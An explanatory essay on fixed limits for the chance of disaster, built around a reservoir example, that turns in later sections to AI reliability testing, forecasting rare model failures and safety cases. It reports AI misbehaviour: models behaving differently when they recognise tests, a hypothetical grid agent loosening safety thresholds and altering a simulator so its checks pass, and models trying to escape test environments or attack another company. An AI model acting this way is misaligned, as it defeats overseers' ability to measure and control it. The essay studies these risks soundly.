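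A limit can also select an option that no surcharge would. In Arzac's example, one portfolio has a 35% chance of ruin and an expected wealth of 0.89, a second has 55% and 0.97, and a third has 75% and 1.12. An investor with a 60% limit picks the second. The second is better than the first only if the surcharge for ruin is below 0.4, but any surcharge that low also makes the third better than the second. Arzac concludes that investors who accept expected utility should work out the best portfolio at every limit, discard those that no surcharge would select, and choose from the rest, rather than fix the limit in advance.

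Other critics wanted to replace the limit with a model of what happens after a breach, such as buying emergency supplies, and what it costs. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) compared this approach with chance constraints and found little evidence that people applied the constraints with the necessary care. They judged chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

### Reasons for a fixed limit

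Arzac's proof won't persuade someone who rejects the axioms for high-stakes choices, and it doesn't address some practical reasons for a fixed limit.

Residents below the dam may have a right not to bear more than a certain risk for the sake of other people's savings. A surcharge can't express this right, because a large enough saving would always outweigh it. The right has to include a numerical limit on risk, since a right to complete safety would forbid even driving past the residents' houses. Because the right concerns what happens to the residents, a limit on the chance of the company losing more than 100 million protects them only if those losses coincide with flooding in their homes.

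A ministry that delegates the decision has a different reason to limit the chance of disaster. It could charge the district water company 248 million after any disaster, but a company with an income of 40 million a year couldn't pay. A bill that exceeds everything the company owns doesn't make it more cautious. The ministry can instead forbid Trim before the storm arrives. This seems to me the best argument for a limit when the owner might go bankrupt.

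A limit is also easier to audit than a judgement about costs and benefits, though an inspector has to check the calculation rather than the results. If a plan has a 0.5% chance of disaster in each storm, there is about a 61% chance that a hundred storms will pass without one. It would take 598 storms in a row without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the plan's chance of disaster is below 0.5%.

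The operator may also distrust her own estimates of the damage. If she can't tell whether an extreme storm would cost 500 million or 5 billion under Trim, a 0.5% limit excludes Trim either way. She may also suspect that pressure to save money would lead her to settle on too low a figure. But applying the limit depends entirely on her estimate of the probability, so the limit gives no protection if her record contains no extreme storm and she takes that record at face value.

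### How bad a breach is

With a limit of 0.5%, Trim would still be unacceptable if it lost 101 million in an extreme storm, even though its expected loss would then be about 6.2 million, half that of Halve. It would become acceptable if that loss fell to 100 million. Keep and Trim both have a 1% chance of losing more than 100 million, so only their expected losses distinguish them, even though Keep loses twice as much when this happens.

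Ignoring how far a loss exceeds the limit can be reasonable. Jansen and colleagues suggest treating all returns below a survival threshold as equally risky, and a bankrupt company may be no worse off with larger debts. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, give the example of a maintenance crew that may cause much the same administrative trouble whether it exceeds its budget of hours by one shift or by three. For a lifetime dose of a toxic drug, they recommend limiting CVaR instead, because the harm grows with the excess. A flood is more like the drug, since deeper water destroys more houses.

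Fixed surcharges also encourage gambling after things have gone wrong, as Arzac notes of investors already below the survival level. Suppose the operator applies the 248 million surcharge and faces a certain loss of 110 million. She would rather take an even chance of losing 90 or 200 million, which raises her expected loss by 35 million but might keep her below the loss that triggers the surcharge.

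A small change in the limit can also change the plan. At 0.99% the operator must choose Halve, and at 1% she may choose Trim. Under every objective the choice changes at some point, but when a surcharge passes 248 million, the two plans are equally good by her own standard. When the limit reaches 1% and she switches to Trim, her chance of disaster jumps from zero to 1% and her expected loss drops by 2.48 million. With only a hundred storms on record, she may not know whether Trim meets the limit.

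### Many permitted risks

A limit on each decision doesn't limit the total. If a hundred operators each accept an independent 1% chance of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is

$$1-0.99^{100}\approx63\%.$$

To keep the chance of any disaster among the hundred operators at 1%, a ministry would have to limit each operator's chance to about 0.01%. If all hundred chose Halve instead of Trim, they would prevent one disaster on average and their combined expected loss would rise by 248 million, so the implied price of preventing a disaster is again 248 million.

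If the dams can fail only together, in a single storm, the chance of any disaster is 1%, but all hundred towns would flood. The expected number of flooded towns is one in both cases. A ministry that limits only the chance of at least one disaster would therefore prefer the dams to fail together, which few people would want.

Aviation regulators divide a total in this way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's rule 25.1309 for large aeroplanes requires any catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be "extremely improbable", which the agency's guidance interprets as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. According to the guidance, serious accidents had historically occurred about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a total of one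 in ten million per flight hour. They then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of one in a billion.

The figure of a hundred failures is an assumption, and an aircraft with a thousand such failures, each exactly at the limit, would have ten times the intended risk. Manufacturers also can't test a new aircraft for a billion hours, so engineers calculate the probability of each failure from the reliability of the aircraft's parts. Because that calculation may be wrong, the rule also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however improbable it seems. A dam regulator could similarly require a second spillway gate without relying on an estimate of how likely the first is to fail.

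### Forecasts that appear to do harm

Free information should never hurt someone who can ignore it. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (1974), Roger Blau gave an example in which it seems to hurt a decision maker with a chance constraint. Perfect and imperfect information both had negative value, and the value of perfect information was lower.

In the reservoir example, suppose the company counts only the cost of releasing water and handles floods by limiting their probability to 1%. It can choose Trim, a plan that costs 5 million but lets the town flood in an extreme storm, or Empty, which costs 30 million and never lets it flood.

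| Information | What the operator does | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | Trim | 5 |
| A forecast that warns of half of all extreme storms | Empty after a warning, otherwise Trim | 5.125 |
| A perfect forecast | Empty before an extreme storm, otherwise Trim | 5.25 |

Without a forecast, Trim just meets the limit. If a perfect forecast shows that an extreme storm is coming, the operator has to choose Empty, because Trim would certainly flood the town. The forecast therefore appears to be worth minus 0.25 million, because the company's accounts leave out the floods it prevents. It removes all risk of flooding, at an average cost of only 25 million per flood prevented.

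Charnes and Cooper (1975) responded to what they called Blau's supposed dilemma, and the argument continued for more than a decade. In 1985, R. Jagannathan introduced a utility function under which the value of information behaved normally. *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* argued that this changed the problem and so did not refute Blau's example. In *Blau's Dilemma Revisited (A Note)*, Nau used another numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the value of information within a chance-constrained model.

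*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds a similar pattern for a person who judges options by their worst expected value over a set of probabilities. Information can't lower that value if she is free to take the same action whatever she learns, but it can if she has to act on it. The operator loses this freedom because the limit applies to her probabilities after the forecast.

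If she applied the limit to the whole policy before seeing the forecast, choosing Trim every time would still meet the 1% limit, and the forecast would have a value of zero instead of a negative one. But she would be leaving the reservoir nearly full while knowing that the town was about to flood, and the policy's 1% risk would do little to justify that to the residents. It is better to put the cost of a flood back into the objective. The perfect forecast then has positive value if a flood counts for more than 25 million.

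### Limits over a series of decisions

Many constraints cover a series of choices, such as a season of water releases or a course of treatment. A standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each action affects the next state and the decision maker seeks the best result while keeping the expected total of some cost within a budget. Expected costs add up from stage to stage, but the chance of exceeding a budget can't be calculated from the stages separately. Kim and Jang show this with two strategies that each cost 0 or 1, with equal probability, at each of two stages. If one coin toss settles both stages, the total exceeds 1 half the time. If each stage has its own toss, the total exceeds 1 a quarter of the time.

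If an operator resets a limit on the chance of disaster partway through a season, the chance over the whole season can exceed the limit. Suppose the ministry allows the operator a 5% chance of disaster over ten independent storms. She can choose Trim for five of them, which gives a 4.9% chance of disaster, and must choose Halve for the rest. If the first five pass safely and she applies the 5% limit afresh, she can choose Trim for the last five too. An operator who always does this has a 9.6% chance of disaster over the season.

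Kim and Jang deal with this by evaluating each complete strategy in advance and choosing the one with the best outcome among those that meet the limit. They tested the method on a simulator of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, with 21 strategies and a budget of 12 treatments per patient. Twelve strategies stayed within the budget on average, but five of them exceeded it for more than 20% of patients, so a 20% limit excluded those five. When they added errors of 15% to the estimates, a rule that looked only at average cost selected strategies that exceeded the budget 42.7% of the time, compared with 12.6% under the 20% limit.

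Strict limits greatly reduced survival. Compared with the best strategy whose average cost stayed within the budget, survival was 46.4 percentage points lower at a 2% limit, 26.6 points lower at a 20% limit, and 2.5 points lower at a 50% limit. The rule based on average cost fell about 3.5 points short of the same strategy. Compared with that rule, the 20% limit prevented roughly thirty overruns per hundred patients but left about 23 fewer survivors. That trade could make sense if the treatments are scarce and other patients need them just as badly. Otherwise, the limit puts the budget ahead of survival, which matters more. Kim and Jang recommend calculating the results for a range of limits, which at least shows how much survival is lost to prevent overruns.

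Terho, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) study influence diagrams, in which arrows connect uncertain events, decisions and consequences. Older methods solve a diagram by working back from the last decision, which generally suits only expected utility. Terho and colleagues instead convert the diagram into a linear optimisation problem with yes-or-no choices. Each path through the diagram, such as "bad forecast, Halve, extreme storm", has a probability. A chance constraint requires the probabilities of the disastrous paths under the chosen strategy to add up to no more than the limit, which the method does not help to set. The number of paths multiplies with every new event, so large diagrams are hard to solve. In their tests, the new formulation was much faster than earlier ones on diagrams with many possible states and no repeating structure.

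### Allowing for errors in the estimates

A plan that meets its limit on paper may not meet it in reality, particularly if somebody chose it from a long list, since some options will look safe by luck. Kim and Jang prove that if there are $m$ strategies and $n$ independent observations of each one's cost, then with probability at least $1-\eta$ the true chance of exceeding the budget is no more than

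$$\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\eta)}{2n}}$$

for every strategy that passes. They apply this to a trial of a phone app that helps people drink less, with 17 ways of scheduling reminders and 349 participants. A nominal limit of 20% on the chance of sending too many reminders guarantees only about 30%, at 95% confidence.

This margin is nearly useless when disasters are rare. With four plans and a hundred storms, it is about 16 percentage points, so a 0.5% limit on the rate of disaster in those storms would guarantee only that the true chance is at most 16.5%. The operator would need about 100,000 storms to reduce the margin to 0.5 points.

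Larger systematic errors can also lead to strategies that go over the budget on average. When Kim and Jang understated all the sepsis costs by 10%, the 20% limit never led to a strategy whose true average cost was over the budget. It did so in 0.7% of cases when they understated costs by 30%, and in 33.1% when they understated them by half. Keeping the average cost within the budget is an easier test than the 20% limit, because a strategy can pass it and still break the limit.

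A planner can also build the margin into the objective. Chernozhukov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Confidence*, choose the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\hat V(\pi)-k\,\hat s(\pi),$$

where $\hat V$ is the policy's estimated average benefit and $\hat s$ is the standard error of that estimate. They set $k$ so that the maximum is a floor. With a stated level of confidence, the policy's true average benefit is at least this high, even though the planner picked the policy by looking at the data.

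Chernozhukov and colleagues apply the rule to 14 American public programmes, measuring the benefit to recipients per dollar of net government spending. Among the programmes for people under 25, the preschool programme Head Start has the highest estimate, 1.84 with a standard error of 0.47. A planner who trusted the estimates would give Head Start the whole budget, but they divide the money between it and a college grant in Wisconsin, estimated at 1.43 with a standard error of 0.38. If the two errors are independent, a 60–40 split lowers the estimated benefit to about 1.68 but raises the ordinary 95% lower bound from 1.07 to 1.15.

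For adults over 25, an employment services programme has the highest estimated benefit, at 1.39, but its standard error is 1.11, so the true benefit could easily be zero. The rule gives large shares to health insurance for single adults (1.16, standard error 0.04) and housing vouchers in Chicago (0.65, standard error 0.03). The vouchers are a puzzling choice, because insurance alone would have a far higher lower bound by the usual calculation.

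A floor of this kind keeps the planner from promising more than the policy delivers on average, but it doesn't limit the chance that a particular family does badly.

### When no option meets the limit

Suppose the ministry allows at most a 0.5% chance of losing more than 20 million. No plan meets this limit, because Keep, Trim and Halve each lose more than 20 million in an extreme storm, which has a probability of 1%, and Empty always loses 30 million.

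Kim and Jang's method gives no recommendation in such cases, which they consider informative because it shows that the budget and the limit are incompatible. This may be useful to a firm that can postpone its project, but the operator can't delay the storm, and if she does nothing while the ministry reconsiders, she has in effect chosen Keep.

Simon thought that people lower their standards when they can't find anything satisfactory. The operator has two standards she could lower, and her choice of plan depends on which one she lowers. If she raises the permitted probability to 1%, she chooses Trim and risks a loss of 500 million. If she keeps the 0.5% limit and raises the permitted loss instead, the first plan to pass is Empty, when the permitted loss reaches 30 million. The ministry should therefore decide in advance which limit to relax.

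## Trained models where one failure is unacceptable

Choosing a model by its average loss seems easiest to defend in machine learning, because one trained model may make millions of decisions. Suppose a ministry is choosing between two models to adjust the gates of its dams. Before counting flood losses, Model A saves $10 more per decision than Model B. But on one decision in 100 million, Model A opens the wrong gate and floods a town, causing $500 million in damage. Model B never makes this error. Floods add $5 per decision to Model A's expected loss, so Model A is still better on average.

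Over a million decisions, A saves $10 million and has about a 1% chance of losing $500 million. A long run of small decisions can therefore amount to one large gamble, much like the operator's choice between Trim and Halve. ERM would probably not account for this risk, because a record of 100,000 decisions has a 99.9% chance of containing no flood. With no flood in the record, A would look better by the full $10 per decision, even if a flood cost a thousand times as much.

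Varshney distinguished systems that make a few dangerous predictions from systems that make billions of harmless ones. A language model that answers the public can make billions of predictions, and a single one can still cause irreversible harm.

### What clean tests can show

Suppose a model fails with probability $p$ on each case, independently of the others. The chance that it passes $n$ tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

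$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, $n$ clean tests therefore rule out any failure rate above about $3/n$. A bound of one in a million takes about three million tests. The 598 storms that an inspector would need to check a 0.5% limit come from the same formula.

Few developers test on that scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. After a thousand tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion queries. After three million such tests, there could still be a thousand failures in a billion queries.

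A good model can also fail the test. If the true failure rate is one in ten million, ten times better than the target, the model still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in three million tests. After one failure, the developer needs about 4.7 million tests in total to support the same bound. She can't repair the fault and repeat the old tests, because she has fitted the model to them.

The formula also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the model will meet in use. She learns much less from a million rewordings of one question than from a million separate questions. If the model can recognise tests and behaves differently during them, no number of passed tests will bound its failure rate in use.

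### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, so a researcher can calculate the chance that a query will produce a harmful answer, even if that answer never appears. They call this the query's elicitation probability. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

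The method takes the ten highest values in the test set and extends the trend among them. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. The method assumes that $-\ln Q(n)$ shrinks by a constant factor each time $n$ grows tenfold. For example, suppose one query in 100 reaches a probability of $10^{-8}$ and one in 1,000 reaches $10^{-6}$. The exponent shrinks in magnitude by a quarter, from $-8$ to $-6$, so the method forecasts that one query in 10,000 will reach $10^{-4.5}$ and one in 100,000 will reach about $10^{-3.4}$, or 0.04%.

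The method was tested on Claude models from 2024, using queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts from 900 queries of the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

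These are good results for failures that hadn't yet happened, but some forecasts were far off. The average error over all test sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. A developer who relies on a single forecast for a catastrophic failure could be badly misled.

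The method also worked on a different kind of failure. Jones and colleagues gave a model many sets of instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer would increase its power or keep it from being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller when no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer the more likely one, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18. Developers most need a forecast in these cases.

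The forecasts covered at most about a thousand times as many queries as the test set contained, and the test queries came from the same source as the queries being forecast. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt their queries to the model. A trend among ordinary queries may therefore be little help in predicting failures on attackers' queries.

### Searching for the worst case

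Random tests are inefficient because most of them fall where the model does well. A tester can instead look for inputs that make it fail. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, argued that expected loss is a poor measure when a single catastrophic failure is unacceptable. They would have preferred the largest loss over all possible inputs, but nobody can compute that for a large network. They therefore considered the worst input close to each recorded one:

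$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell\big(m(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $m$ is the model, $y$ is the correct label for picture $x$, and $N(x)$ contains the pictures that differ from $x$ by at most a small amount in each pixel. This measure still averages over pictures, but it scores each picture by its most damaging small change.

Even this maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so testers use a search program, and the result depends on how good the program is. Uesato and colleagues used better searches to attack several published defences against such changes. The first and last rows below are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and the others are for ImageNet, a set of larger ones.

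| Defence | Accuracy under the original search | Accuracy under a stronger search |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the picture towards typical ones | 75% | about 10% |
| Cleaning the picture with a second network | 75% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding it at random | 36% | about 1% |
| Compressing it | 15% | 0% |
| Training on attacked pictures | 47% | no lower |

The network that cleaned pictures had won a competition against more than a hundred attacks, but the attackers had no access to the defended model. The original search in the table had looked for pictures that fooled the undefended model. When Uesato and colleagues searched for pictures that fooled the two networks together, they found one for every picture they tried. Compression defeated the usual search because that search follows the slope of the loss, and compression leaves no slope to follow. Pictures that fooled the model still existed,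 and a search that tried small random changes found them.

So a search that finds no failures proves little by itself, although any failure it does find is real. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the search would have found failures if there had been any. For the last defence, they had some evidence that it would have, since only 0.2% of pictures had a failure that their alternative search found and the usual one missed.

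Developers can also train a model on the failures they find. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, Ziegler and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block story continuations in which somebody gets hurt. Contractors looked for injuries that it let through, and the researchers added these to the training data. Afterwards, the time a contractor needed to find a failure rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary text. This is progress, but a person could probably still get an injury past the classifier within an hour.

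Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in use. Such failures still matter if an attacker chooses the inputs, like the saboteur upstream of the reservoir, but they matter much less if the inputs are determined by natural conditions such as the weather.

### Refusing an action on a plausible suspicion

Tests and searches happen before anyone uses the model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking each action just before the system takes it. The check uses a set of theories about the world, each with a probability based on the data so far. It rejects an action if the probability of harm exceeds a limit $C$ under any sufficiently plausible theory. This is a chance constraint that uses a cautious bound on the probability of harm instead of an average estimate.

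Given a number $\alpha$, a theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. With only two theories, the less probable one counts as plausible if its probability is at least $\alpha$.

Suppose a model proposes Trim, and harm means a loss above 100 million. If the climate is stable, which has a probability of 95%, the chance of harm is 1%. If the climate has changed, the chance is 10%. The average is

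$$0.95\times0.01+0.05\times0.10=1.45\%,$$

so a check that averaged over the theories would allow Trim under a 2% limit. With $\alpha=0.002$, both theories are plausible and the bound is 10%, so the check rejects Trim and the operator falls back on Halve.

If no extreme storm comes, the probability of the changed-climate theory falls with each storm, but takes 35 storms to drop below 0.2%. Halve costs 7 million more than Trim per storm, so refusing Trim costs 245 million in total. With $\alpha=0.1$, the check would have allowed Trim from the start.

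Bengio and colleagues prove a guarantee that justifies choosing a small $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory always remains among the plausible ones, and the bound is never too low. In the example, if the climate has changed, the chance that the check ever discards the right theory is at most 4%. The guarantee assumes that the true theory was on the list to begin with.

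When there are many theories, the guarantee can require giving up a lot of reward. Bengio and colleagues tested the check on a simulated game in which an agent repeatedly picks one of ten actions, and a reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game. The actions with the best average rewards are therefore also the most dangerous. There are 1,024 equally probable theories about the rewards, so a 95% guarantee requires an $\alpha$ below about 0.00005. The check rejected almost all actions when $\alpha$ was near zero, which led to few explosions and little reward, and rejected few when $\alpha$ was near 1, which led to frequent explosions. Between these extremes, it did slightly better or slightly worse than averaging over the theories.

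The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the cautious bound unless the guarantee itself justifies the refusals. At a limit of 10%, even a check that used the true theory allowed many explosions, because the risk permitted on each turn added up over as many as 25 turns.

The game ended when the check rejected every action. A dam operator in a storm can't just stop, so the proposal needs a safe fallback. Bengio and colleagues also leave open how to limit overcaution, how to estimate the probabilities in a realistic system, and how to stop the agent from finding loopholes in the check.

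### When the loss itself is wrong

All these methods depend on a correct description of harm. If the reservoir accounts included only the cost of releasing water and omitted the town's losses, Keep would have zero loss in every storm. Expected loss would then select Keep, and so would the more cautious criteria of minimax loss, minimax regret and CVaR, leaving the town unprotected.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study this problem for very capable systems. In one of their examples, an agent manages an electricity grid's software and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. A less competent agent would have been harmless because it could not have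 made these changes.

Their theorem concerns an agent that knows its environment and maximises the expected value of a fixed reward, which depends only on outcomes. Suppose the designer wants an average result of at least $v$ on her own true scale. The reward must then contain at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left[v\log_2\frac{v}{\epsilon}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-\epsilon}\right]$$

bits of information about what she wants. Here $p$ is the highest probability with which such an agent could bring about any one outcome chosen in advance. The number $\epsilon$ reflects how well things would turn out if the agent pursued a goal unrelated to her wishes, and is close to zero if almost all such goals lead to disaster.

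Marklund and colleagues conclude that the designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information, but this depends heavily on the numbers. If $v$ is 0.5, $\epsilon$ is one in a thousand and $p$ is one in a million, the formula gives about four million bits, or half a megabyte, which is very little. They suggest, though, that describing one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes because most would turn out to be unattainable.

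The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. But people generalise, so somebody who dislikes one flood will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with equal value, but still assume that the groups are unrelated. Their model also excludes a designer who corrects the reward while watching the agent work, though they consider such correction a promising remedy.

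They define catastrophe by an average result, so an agent that usually does very well but has a 1% chance of destroying everything could pass their threshold. The theorem therefore doesn't settle how much weight a rare disaster should have. It does support limiting how hard a system pursues its objective. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the reward contains, some combination of reward and restraint gives a better average result than an agent that knows nothing about its environment or the designer's wishes would achieve, though the proof doesn't show how to find the right degree of restraint.

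### Safety cases for AI

No single method gives a trustworthy failure rate, so developers have begun to combine several in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The practice comes from older safety-critical industries.

OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

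Some of its guidelines are fixed limits. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further work. A monitoring system should be able to pause a run before it causes harm. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese report on the same guidelines, a run should also pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and any one of several senior reviewers should be able to veto the run. This veto treats reviewers much as Bengio and colleagues treat plausible theories, because the run continues only if the most worried reviewer accepts it.

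The worst-case evidence comes from attacks on the safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that teams of the company's strongest models continually try to escape their isolated test environments, reach the internet or contact agents they should not be able to reach. This is a much stronger search for failures than random testing, but the lesson from Uesato and colleagues still applies, because a more capable successor may escape even if these models fail to.

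OpenAI also uses several layers of protection, including isolation and monitoring, and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It wrote that its own agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why it should not rely on isolation alone. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. Four layers that each missed one dangerous act in a hundred would together miss only one in 100 million if their failures were independent, but still one in a hundred if a single weakness made them all miss the same acts.

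These documents are less definite about how much risk is acceptable. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system that reaches the "High" level of dangerous capability can be released only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for a case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to "acceptable levels". Neither phrase gives a number comparable to aviation's one in a billion. A number would make the standard clearer, but testing could not confirm a risk that small.

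Unlike the reservoir operator, a developer can usually wait. OpenAI paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause when it called for common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. If every developer has to stop at the same threshold, none loses ground to a rival by stopping.
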